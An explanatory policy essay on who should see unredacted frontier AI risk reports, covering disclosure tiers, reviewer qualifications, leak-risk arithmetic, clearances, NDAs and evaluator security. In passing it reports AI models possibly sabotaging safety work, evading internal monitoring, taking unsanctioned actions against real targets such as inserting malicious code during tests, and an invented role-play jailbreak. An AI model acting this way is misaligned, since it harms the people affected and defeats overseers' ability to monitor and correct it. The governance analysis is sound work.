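# Who should see the full version of AI risk disclosures

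## What is the restricted tier, and what is kept in it?

Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, write assessments of the catastrophic harm those models might do. They often publish a shortened public version and keep the full version for their own staff and a few outsiders, who make up the restricted tier. Governments that study dangerous AI capabilities must also decide how much of their findings to publish and who sees the rest. The tier can be as small as one nonprofit or as large as agencies in several countries, and there is no settled rule about who belongs in it.

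One well-documented case is the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. The report was practice for the documents that the company's safety policy would require for more capable models, according to the accompanying announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

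Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting text from the public version. Some passages would directly increase the risk of misuse. Others were commercially sensitive, and Anthropic judged that publishing them would benefit the public too little to justify the exposure. The company showed the uncut text to its Alignment Stress-Testing team (an internal group that challenges the company's safety arguments), to its wider technical staff, and to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. METR was the only outsider Anthropic named, so this restricted tier had one member. Anthropic gave nearly the same reasons in its later risk report on the model Mythos Preview.

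The gaps are small. Anthropic removed one "weak mitigating factor" from the part on whether the model might deliberately do poor safety research, and some detail from a footnote on the automatic filters for training data. It also removed a rough estimate of how much more effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and part of the comparison between Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), only the compute estimate and the Opus 4.1 comparison had any bearing on METR's conclusions. METR accepted both of Anthropic's grounds, but the harm it described was mostly commercial, since publication would plausibly have helped competitors.

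METR also received much that was never in the report. Anthropic gave it internal evidence that Opus 4 fell short of a threshold for dangerous autonomy, the exact prompts from one of its tests, and a private report by another testing group, Apollo Research. Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the pilot report, recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR could ask many parts of the company for information directly. Access to the restricted tier can therefore include much more than the unredacted report.

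### Four kinds of withheld material

Anthropic has added grounds for withholding material since the pilot. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs its risk reports, lists legal obligations (including export controls and national security restrictions), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Privacy seldom has much to do with how large a risk is. Public safety covers both dangerous knowledge and fixable flaws, which need different handling. Sorting withheld material into hazardous technical detail, unpatched weaknesses, trade secrets and government secrets is more useful for deciding who should read what.

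Hazardous technical detail is knowledge that would help somebody do harm, such as a step-by-step account of how a small group could make a pathogen with a model's assistance. It is the clearest example of an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Once the knowledge has spread, no software update can make it harmless again. The main worry is a reader who intends harm but lacks the skill to do it. A biosecurity specialist at a rival company is a much smaller worry, and may even need the account to build safeguards.

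An unpatched weakness is a flaw in one safeguard, and it mostly loses its value to an attacker once the owner repairs it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contained several. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, noted that Anthropic publicly admitted there were simple ways to disable its monitoring of AI use inside the company, but described them only in the unredacted version. The stated purpose was to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The second reason is unusual for secrecy, because it is meant to stop a future AI model from learning how to escape monitoring. The report also listed ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic cut the caveats on six of them and did not identify which six.

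Trade secrets do the most damage when they reach a competitor. A civil servant or a university researcher can do little with an estimate of training compute except pass it on. The company bears the direct loss, although Anthropic argued in the pilot report that leaks of its intellectual property could also raise catastrophic risk, assuming that its own success lowers that risk. Any developer could assume the same about itself, so the assumption is weak support for secrecy unless someone outside the company agrees with it.

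Governments control who can read their secrets through security clearances, so the developer does not choose the readers. The concern is usually that a hostile state will get the information. Anthropic promises the outside reviewers of its risk reports that it will not cut material merely because it is sensitive or might leak, except where the law requires the cut or the cut protects its legal rights. A reviewer could therefore see every trade secret in a report and still not see a classified paragraph.

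A single list of readers for all four kinds of material will either keep people from a part they need or give them a part they could abuse. A competitor's safety team is a sensible audience for a biological threat assessment but a very bad one for training methods. An intelligence agency may have the necessary clearances and no interest in selling chatbots, but if it breaks into computer systems, it could use unpatched weaknesses to do so.

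The public often cannot tell which kind of material a gap contains. Anthropic's policy is to disclose every cut in the public version and to try to give a brief reason, but the company concedes that the reason will often be very general. One entry in the table of contents of its February *Risk Report* (2026) reads only "[Appendix redacted]", which hides even the subject. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had removed one incident entirely from the August report, and that a Claude model it used as a reviewer rated that incident among the most informative about how well its models are aligned. The model wrote in its review that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account instead. This objection is fair wherever the danger lies in the details of an event and not in the fact that it happened.

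Other publishers do not mark every gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot exercise with AI companies. METR let the companies remove or anonymise their nonpublic information, and flagged a removal only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Readers outside the restricted tier therefore have to make some assumption about unmarked omissions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found Anthropic's August report mildly reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

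### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, made a more systematic attempt to sort material by audience in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). Its scheme covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The Forum worries about information hazards and also about "attention hazards", the danger that a publication points malicious people towards an idea they had not considered. The scheme restricts information by default and allows a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will create neither hazard.

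| Tier | What goes in it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific domain; general methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations | Anyone |
| 2. Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results\*; techniques for enhancing the model's performance\* | Relevant government agencies, trusted members of the research community, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators |
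| 3. Private | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private datasets | Those responsible for safeguarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies |

An asterisk marks an item whose tier may change with the result of the test. Eight of the eighteen items in the Forum's own list have one, so a developer can start from the table but still has to use judgement. The restricted tier here means everyone outside the developer who sees more than the public does. It includes all of the Forum's trusted networks and the few outsiders who receive private material.

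A harmless, invented example shows how the sorting works. Suppose a developer treats reviving dried sourdough starter as a dangerous skill. It runs an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Forty adults who have never baked each get a packet of dried starter and one week to revive it. Twenty of them may use only web search, and 6 (30%) succeed. The other twenty may also use the model, and 13 (65%) succeed.

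The developer can publish the question, the field (fermentation), the trial's design, the participants' lack of experience and both percentages. It should add that forty people is a small sample. It can also name the model and print one sample task with the yeast strain blanked out.

Trusted networks would get the explanation. Most people in the web-search group used water that was too hot, and the model corrected exactly that mistake. They would also get the full scoring sheet and a description of the tools and prompts with which the developer's staff drew the best performance out of the model. (This last item is contentious. The Forum reports that many experts want such techniques public, and suggests that a rough figure, say thirty hours of staff effort, might be safe to publish.)

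Suppose a tester discovers that the model refuses to discuss sourdough but gives complete instructions when the user asks for them as dialogue in a play. The developer keeps that trick private, sharing it only with the people who need it to act, perhaps the evaluator and a government security body. The trusted networks may learn that a flaw of this sort exists, but not the model or the method. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a set period (the Forum suggests twelve months as an example), the details can be shared more widely. The baking texts in the training data and the unpublished question bank stay private too.

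A different result would have changed the sorting. If only 7 of the 20 people with the model had succeeded, the developer would probably claim that the model gives no real help. The Forum notes that some experts want more disclosure behind claims of inability, so that outsiders can check them. If 19 had succeeded, the developer might publish little beyond an overall risk level. Withholding the details is a sensible defence against misuse, but it means that the public version gets thinner as the findings get worse. Outside readers therefore matter most for the worst findings, because the public can't examine them as closely.

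The Forum specifies what material to restrict much more clearly than who may see it. Its list of recipients includes "trusted members of the research community" without giving a test for trust, and it does not specify which governments' agencies count as relevant. The Forum's member companies also included "other AI model developers", which allows them to share the material with each other. That may be reasonable for biological threats, but it is hard to reconcile with the pilot sabotage report, where Anthropic was withholding much of the removed text from competitors.

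### Reading about a risk and using the model

Permission to read a full risk report is different from permission to use the model it describes. When Anthropic published the pilot report, Claude Opus 4 was already on general release, so almost anyone could use the model, but METR was the only party outside the company that could read the whole assessment. With Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026, anyone could read the public version of the risk report, but Anthropic offered the model by invitation only, as rud.is describes. An invitation to use the model does not entitle the user to read the unredacted report.

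A reviewer may need both access to the model and information about it. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that METR's access through an API (an interface for sending requests to the model from other software) and its information about the model were together sufficient to draw out the model's best performance. METR needed to test the model to check that performance for itself, but testing alone would not have revealed how Anthropic trained or monitored the model.

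Who learns of a risk first can depend on who has access to the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 and other models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. According to rud.is, 10 of 122 runs of one challenge led to unsanctioned actions against real targets, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August report. For a time the institute knew more about that risk than Anthropic did, and could partly decide who else should know.

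### The candidate readers

The main candidates for access to the restricted tier are government staff (some of whom the law already names as recipients), legislators, academic and nonprofit researchers, competing developers, and other states. The choice among them is disputed because every added reader can leak or exploit the material, and the reader best equipped to judge a risk is often also well equipped to profit from the secret. But if the tier is very small, or the developer picks all of its members, the public has little reason to believe that the withheld material supports the published conclusion.

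## What should qualify someone to see the full version?

A reader should be admitted to the restricted tier if they can do something useful with the full version and are unlikely to let it leak. Readers often meet only one of these conditions. For example, a health ministry may have the power to act on a warning about a pathogen but no secure room to read it in, while an intelligence agency has secure rooms but usually no authority over hospitals.

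Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, drew up an early list of tests that covers both qualities. They want a government body to have:

- information security: the capacity to protect highly sensitive material and prevent its spread or misuse
- technical competence: the ability to understand the material and draw conclusions from it
- governance capacity: the resources and legal authority to design a response and carry it out
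- independence: incentives to carry out that response consistently and impartially

Outside experts from universities and civil society also need very good information security and significant expertise in a relevant field, especially one where the government lacks expertise. Kolt and colleagues also want them to have a "security mindset", meaning the ability and inclination to spot weaknesses in AI systems and ways to exploit them. The experts do not need legal authority, because they advise the governments and companies that act.

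Kolt and colleagues admitted that governments would need time and talent to build up the combination of qualities on their list. They also suggested sending cyber findings to cybersecurity agencies and biological findings to biosecurity agencies, which could let each agency qualify for the part it understands.

The Frontier Model Forum has a shorter test, which would reveal a specific weakness in a model only to people for whom the information is "decision relevant". This is close to the "need to know" rule in classified work, under which people see restricted material only if a task requires it, whatever their clearance. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds a practical reason for the test. Material with no clear bearing on the recipient's decisions is noise, and the people who most need a warning may never get it if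 nobody has the job of receiving it.

Relevance also depends on timing. According to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), evaluators can prepare their tests better if they know when a model will finish training, and governments can plan cybersecurity and police responses before its release. An official who gets the same facts a month after release can use them for fewer decisions.

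Taken literally, though, the Forum's test excludes readers whose job is to check the work. A statistician who finds that a developer has misread its own experiment has no decision to make, but the correction could change other people's decisions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has a better rule for such people, which offers sensitive material to vetted third parties who will replicate the work or red-team it (attack it in search of flaws). They qualify because they can't do that job from the public version.

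Some readers have a claim to the full version that does not depend on their abilities. At the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants wanted the level of detail to vary with a reader's security clearance or legal mandate. A body may have a legal right to material that it is badly equipped to understand or protect. In that case, the tests can help decide how it reads the material but can't be used to deny it access.

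### Independence from the developer

Kolt and colleagues call their outside experts independent, but none of the qualities they ask for would establish independence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) links trustworthy assessment to a lack of commercial and contractual ties to developers. A strict version of that standard would exclude anyone who signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a reader to pass on what they are shown, because the NDA is itself a contractual tie to the developer.

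The rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) are easier to apply. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Individual reviewers and everyone above them in the reporting chain must also have no financial interest in the company, and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic particularly wants them to know how such tests can give misleading results.

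Anthropic also wants reviewers with a reason to be candid. Its policy would rule out a team that depends "entirely" on work from Anthropic and its peers for its income and standing. This test is lenient, because an evaluator that earned nine-tenths of its income from AI developers could pass despite having an obvious reason to keep them happy.

### What a qualified reader can receive

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes in some detail what information developers could share when they cannot publish it. It covers the models that a developer uses for its own privileged work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining its infrastructure. Outsiders see little of this work, and a misaligned model doing it could cause serious damage, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor.

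One proposal is for the developer to publish a summary and send the sensitive remainder to trusted third parties, such as the evaluator METR, or to regulators. The remainder includes figures for computing power that the developer cannot usefully summarise, or that might provoke competitors to race. It also includes which training pipelines models work in, how much autonomy they have there, and which employees may use them.

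Charnock and colleagues divide safety measures into alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which detect when the model or its users do something forbidden. Developers can usually publish descriptions of alignment practices, since these rarely expose a specific weakness, but descriptions of monitoring systems should go to the smaller audience because they might help someone evade the monitoring. Some facts need to be restricted only briefly. For example, auditors and regulators could learn how an internal model is related to the public ones shortly before everyone else does.

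This arrangement protects a developer from public embarrassment, but Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator could still find the company's practices inadequate. A regulator should be able to reach that conclusion, because otherwise there would be no point in informing it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that only auditors or key government decision makers should see some measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, to protect trade secrets or staff privacy. It also suggests that governments collect figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Many more people could see the totals, but with so few frontier developers they would hide little, because each company could subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the others'.

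### How many readers are too many?

Even well-qualified readers sometimes leak, and a simple model shows how the risk grows with their number. Suppose that reader i leaks the full version with probability pᵢ, and that each reader's behaviour is independent of the others'. Reader i keeps the secret with probability 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these probabilities together (the symbol Π means a product) gives the chance that everybody keeps it, so the chance of at least one leak is:

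1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

A new reader makes things worse only by leaking something that nobody else leaks. Let L be the harm done by a leak and Vᵢ the value of reader i's access, in the same units. Admitting reader i is worthwhile when:

Vᵢ > pᵢ × Π(1 − pⱼ) × L

Here j runs over the readers already admitted. The product on the right is the chance that all of them keep the secret.

Take some invented figures, with every reader having a 1% chance of leaking:

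| Readers already admitted | Chance of any leak | Added by five more readers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 4 percentage points |
| 200 | 87% | 0.7 percentage points |

If a leak would do $100 million of harm, admitting the 21st reader is justified only if that person adds about $820,000 of value, while the 201st needs to add only about $134,000. The threshold falls because the secret has probably already leaked by then.

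Applying the rule to one candidate at a time can also exclude a group worth admitting. Suppose each reader's access is worth 600,000 dollars, but admitting the first candidate would cause an expected 1 million dollars of harm. The developer turns that candidate away, and then everyone else for the same reason. Yet 200 such readers admitted together would bring 120 million dollars of value against about 87 million of expected harm. A developer should therefore compare whole groups of readers as well as individuals. This isn't a good argument for enormous restricted tiers, though, because the tenth reviewer mostly finds what the first nine found.

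Anthropic already circulates the full version widely inside the company. Its policy commits it to sharing final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted ones with all staff who hold its regular internal clearance. The 200 can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. If each of them had a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would already be the 87% shown in the table, so refusing five outside reviewers for fear of a leak would make little sense.

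However, employees may be much less likely to leak than that, because they have jobs to lose and the company controls the systems they read on. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 200 leaks is only 18%, the same as for 20 readers at 1%. Five outsiders at 1% would then add 4 points again. So the 200-employee rule doesn't show that outsiders are harmless, but it does mean that a developer who turns one away for fear of leaks should be able to say why that person is riskier than one more employee.

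### Where the leak model fails

Leaks are often correlated. If ten researchers read a report on the same university server, a single intrusion can expose all their copies. An eleventh reader there adds little risk, but a reader at another university gives attackers a second server to target. If 200 employees could leak only together, through one breach with a 1% chance of happening, the total risk would be 1%, rather than the 87% it would be if each independently had a 1% chance of leaking. A developer should therefore count organisations and computer systems as well as people.

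Leaks can also be partial. Someone may reveal that a monitoring system has a hole without explaining how to get through it, but the model uses the same value of L whether or not the leak includes that explanation. It also treats every leak after the first as adding no harm, which is wrong if the first gives a training method to a competitor and the next gives a weapon recipe to a terrorist. A developer can reduce the damage in advance by sharing less. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its raw parameter values, and less sensitive, so readers who need only the structure should not be given the values.

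Theft by a capable state is a bigger problem for the model, because pᵢ then depends on the thief as well as the reader. The thief will look for the least secure holder and try harder when the material is more valuable. A scrupulous professor with a badly protected laptop is an easier target than a gossip who can read the report only in a locked room. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept a disclosure on its way to the recipient, and want developers to protect it as carefully as they protect secrets internally. A clean record is also weak evidence of security, because competent spies conceal their thefts.

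Readers also differ in risk, which an average hides. The formula can account for this if someone knows each reader's chance of leaking. Adding one reader with a 10% chance to a group of 20 careful readers raises the chance of a leak by about 8 percentage points, slightly more than adding ten more careful readers would. But the formula leaves out readers who do harm without leaking anything. A rival company, for example, can use a stolen training method while keeping it secret. Kolt and colleagues list misuse by intended recipients among the hazards of their scheme, and the rule for admission needs an extra term on its right-hand side to cover this harm.

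### Matching the reader to the material

The downside of letting someone see the full version depends on what it contains. Kolt and colleagues would give only governments the details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, computing power and training data. They would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with governments, outside experts and developers that contribute their own information. They admit that the categories overlap, because an advanced alignment technique is both a capability and a safety measure.

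Kolt and colleagues' examples from biology are harder to defend. They would share information about a model's general skill at designing experiments only with governments, but would also give competitors and outside experts the results of tests on whether it can tell someone how to make a pandemic pathogen. This division protects commercial information better than it contains hazards, although they do suggest that developers could limit reports of dangerous capabilities to some of the participating government bodies.

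The division would also have hampered METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, because only governments would have received the redacted estimate of training compute. Charnock and colleagues would let an evaluator see such a figure under an NDA, which suits that case better.

The table below covers each of the four kinds of withheld material for each candidate reader. The columns for government staff, researchers and competitors draw on the proposals by Kolt and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues and the Forum, with some adjustments for the problems above. The columns for legislators and other states are inferences from the same tests.

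| Withheld material | Government staff | Legislators | Academic and nonprofit researchers | Competing developers | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous technical detail | Specialist agencies for that hazard | The threat and its severity, without the method | Specialists with strong information security | Safety teams that need it to build safeguards | What they need for defence |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Agencies that will help to repair or contain the flaw | That a flaw exists, and when the repair is due | Evaluators who test the flaw or the repair | Those whose own models may have the same flaw | Those whose systems are exposed; others after the repair |
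| Trade secrets | Regulators, where the secret affects the risk | Seldom | Reviewers who need it to check the conclusion, under an NDA | No | No |
| Government secrets | Cleared staff with a need to know | Those whose office entitles them | Cleared reviewers with a need to know | Cleared staff, if the government agrees | Only by agreement with the government that owns the secret |

One risk report may contain all four kinds, so following the table means preparing several versions of it. Anthropic's policy allows something similar for outside review, where reviewers may take different sections according to their expertise, provided at least one of them sees each section. The drawback is that perhaps no outsider reads the whole argument, and a mistake can easily be in how the chapter on what a model can do relates to the chapter on the safeguards that supposedly stop it.

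### Who should apply the tests?

For now, developers mostly choose who sees their disclosures. Charnock and colleagues accept that, until the risks of disclosure are clearer, it will be "up to labs" to decide what to disclose publicly and what to disclose privately. Some companies commit more firmly than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, 90% for specifying what they will share with peers and government. Low scorers treated outsiders only as sources of advice, or used words such as "may" and "aim to", which are little help to a researcher whom the company has refused.

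A developer knows its own secrets best, but it also has a motive to pick lenient readers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the company's directors, has had the power to approve or reject external reviewers since April 2026, according to the policy's update log from Anthropic (2026). This is a real check, although the company still proposes the reviewers.

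*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, take more of the decision away from the interested party. A confidential panel would examine the material that authors want to restrict, because they may exaggerate its sensitivity to avoid publishing it. The panel could move the material to a more open tier if it is not sensitive enough. If authors refuse to show the evidence even in confidence, their claim could stay in the paper but could not support a conclusion such as "below threshold". A conference can enforce this rule because researchers want it to accept their papers. A developer that publishes a risk report on its own website does not need anyone's acceptance, so a similar panel would need backing from a law or a contract.

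Whoever decides could publish the criteria in advance or judge each case individually. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a detailed proposal for publishing the criteria for choosing "trusted partners". These organisations receive powerful models before general release under the US framework created by Executive Order 14409, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them. Trusted partners receive models rather than risk reports, but the problem of choosing them is much the same.

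The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to draft criteria, take public comments and publish the result. A partner might have to show that it has a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to protect its access, and a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage. It would also have to log its use of the model. An applicant could have a business relationship with the developer, but could not be chosen because of it. The Federation estimates the cost at $2.5 million initially and under $1 million a year afterwards.

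Its main argument is that unpublished criteria favour whoever already knows the people in charge. It cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up in 2021 without clear membership rules. Large cloud and security companies dominated the first group of members, and CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join. With published criteria, a small organisation can check whether it qualifies and work on whatever it lacks.

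Secret criteria also go uncorrected. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes this point about the classified threshold that decides which models the US framework covers. Developers may not know in advance whether a model meets it, and the public has no chance to comment. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the framework with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine.

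The case for discretion is that nobody can foresee every finding, so the right reader for a strange flaw may be someone nobody thought to list. The Forum calls its own recommendations on biology "general rather than absolute". Some qualities are also hard to put on a checklist. When Anthropic planned in October 2024 to relax safeguards for selected users of its models, one of its two criteria was their "overall trustworthiness". And a hostile intelligence service can learn from published criteria which credentials its front organisation should acquire.

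These are good reasons to keep the details of background checks secret, but much weaker reasons to hide the criteria. An impostor learns almost nothing from a rule that readers need relevant expertise, secure storage and no shares in the developer. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar compromise for reviewing models, in which the tests are classified but developers can tell from a public measure whether they face review. For readers of risk reports, the developer or government could publish the criteria and name the body that applies them, while keeping the body's investigative methods private. It could still admit an unlisted expert in an emergency, provided it recorded its reasons and someone outside the organisation reviewed them afterwards.

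## How are readers vetted and bound to secrecy?

After choosing a reader, a developer or government still needs some assurance that the reader will keep the secret. Governments use security clearances for classified information, and companies mostly rely on NDAs. Some public bodies also share confidential data with outside researchers without requiring a clearance, provided the researchers pass vetting and follow strict rules. These methods were not designed for AI risk reports, and most of them exclude some people who could judge one well.

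### Security clearances

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that it can trust someone with classified information up to a given level. In the US, a federal agency or a contractor that does classified work has to sponsor the candidate for a job that requires access. Investigators then interview the candidate, along with relatives, friends, employers and neighbours. An adjudicator weighs the findings against national guidelines covering drug use, debts, foreign contacts and other matters. The need-to-know rule still applies to anyone who passes.

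*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), examines how this system would cope if the US government needed to bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks during a crisis. A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance that also covers "sensitive compartmented information", a category of intelligence with extra access controls, takes at least six months and often a year or more. Experts who join the government also have to go through hiring, and even the faster routes routinely take three to six months.

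An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so tightly that it hardly helps. LawAI sees more promise in clearing experts in advance, leaving them in their ordinary jobs and calling them in when a crisis starts, perhaps through a national reserve corps. This would also suit risk reports, because a standing group of cleared reviewers could start reading the day a report arrived. The group would need regular work, though, because contractors have to get a new clearance after 24 months without access to classified information.

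Only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance, although agencies can sometimes give non-citizens limited access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who can't get a clearance must be smaller, because the 70% includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Even so, a restricted tier that admitted only cleared readers would probably exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

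Some citizens face obstacles too. LawAI's interviewees reported that certain agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others disregard it after several years. Many AI specialists also own shares in AI companies, and a criminal law bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from taking part in matters that directly affect their own finances. Contractors' staff are mostly exempt from these rules, so working under a contract is easier for specialists who don't want to sell their shares.

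The clearance process assesses trustworthiness but not expertise. An accountant with a Top Secret clearance may be unable to judge whether a biology test supports the conclusion a developer drew from it. The sponsoring agency may not notice this gap, since LawAI found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess AI specialists.

Cleared readers sign an open-ended secrecy agreement with the government, and many must submit their later writing for review. The courts enforce these terms strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up all the profits from a book he had published without review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. Someone who leaks classified material can face ten years in prison. An academic might reasonably hesitate to accept these terms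 just to read one report.

### Nondisclosure agreements

A clearance covers only classified information, and most of a developer's risk report isn't classified. An outside reviewer will therefore usually sign an NDA with the developer, even if they hold a clearance. The NDA defines what is confidential, what the reader may use it for, whom they may show it to and how long the duty lasts. It normally exempts facts that are already public or that the reader learned independently. Because an NDA requires no background investigation, the parties can agree on it in days, but the developer learns nothing about the reader's character from it.

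The most important clause for a reviewer is the one on publication. A narrow clause lets the developer remove confidential facts from a draft, while a broad one lets it approve or reject the whole draft, and so block criticism. Even a narrow clause can let the developer suppress criticism if it alone decides what is confidential, because a finding such as "the monitoring misses most attempts" is both confidential and critical. Reviewers can protect themselves by reserving the right to publish their overall conclusion and to say whether the removed text affected it. METR did the latter in its review of Anthropic's pilot report.

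If a reader breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for damages or ask a court to block publication. Damages are a weak deterrent when the secret is worth far more than the reader owns. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for an individual, but prosecutors have to prove intent. A professional evaluator probably worries more about losing access to future reports.

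Whistleblower law limits what an NDA can forbid. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. However, many AI risks involve no violation. If a reviewer learns that a developer plans to release a model that sabotaged its own safety tests, and the release is legal, the Act doesn't protect the reviewer for reporting it.

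California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, bars frontier developers from using a contract to stop their own risk staff from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. It does not protect outside reviewers. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors and the self-employed as well as employees, but only when they report breaches of the law. An NDA for risk reports should fill the gap by naming a government body to which the reader may report a serious danger, even if no law has been broken.

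Export controls may bar foreign readers from the full report even if they sign an NDA. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality. Just Security argues that a model's output can itself be controlled technology, and that testing for chemical or biological weapons risks could reveal it to the testers. A risk report that reproduced the output would raise the same problem. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

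The government can also impose such controls suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Just Security suggests screening people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality, looking at things like regular travel to certain countries or business ties there, with deeper checks for more sensitive access. This is fairer and probably a better test, since a citizen can also work for a foreign state. But companies can't easily run such checks themselves. When a California employer commissions certain background reports, the candidate can request a copy, which could show a suspected agent what investigators know.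 Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation.

### How METR keeps developers' secrets

People who sign an NDA can still have insecure laptops or indiscreet colleagues. METR, whose work depends on developers' willingness to share information with it, has built a detailed system to address both problems and has described it as it stood in February 2026.

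METR assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can prompt the model or see its answers, and they work in a separate, secret copy of METR's code. These restrictions limit what one careless employee or stolen account can expose.

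METR also checks the backgrounds and references of the people it hires. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and prediction market bets on subjects staff have inside knowledge about. Staff can also reveal something by confirming that METR does not have access to a model, because if they then decline to comment on another model, the listener can guess that METR has access to that one.

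METR limits which devices can log in and which programs they can run, and it commissions security tests at least once a year. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor assesses the design of an organisation's controls on a single date. The certification is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that the controls work over time.

Under this system, METR's staff may comment on developers only when public information fully supports the comment. For example, they can point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official statements, they should not say that no company is close to a given capability. The rule is sensible, because an evaluator's offhand opinion can reveal what they have seen. But it also means that some of the best-informed people outside the companies are less free to speculate in public than people who have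 seen no confidential information.

A professor working alone could not copy most of these measures, so someone else will have to provide the security if such readers are to see hazardous material.

### Sworn researchers in the United States

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers let outside economists and other social scientists study confidential records about individual people and businesses, mostly in secure rooms on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks.

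Researchers applying to use the U.S. Census Bureau's restricted data first submit a proposal. According to the Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, they must show that public data would not answer their question and that the project would benefit the Bureau's own programmes. The Bureau takes up to twelve weeks to decide. Successful applicants then undergo a background investigation, including fingerprinting and an interview, for which they should allow at least three to four months.

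Foreigners can apply, though their investigations take longer. Every applicant, American or not, must have lived in the US for 36 of the previous 60 months and belong to a US-based institution. Working abroad for three months or more suspends a researcher's status.

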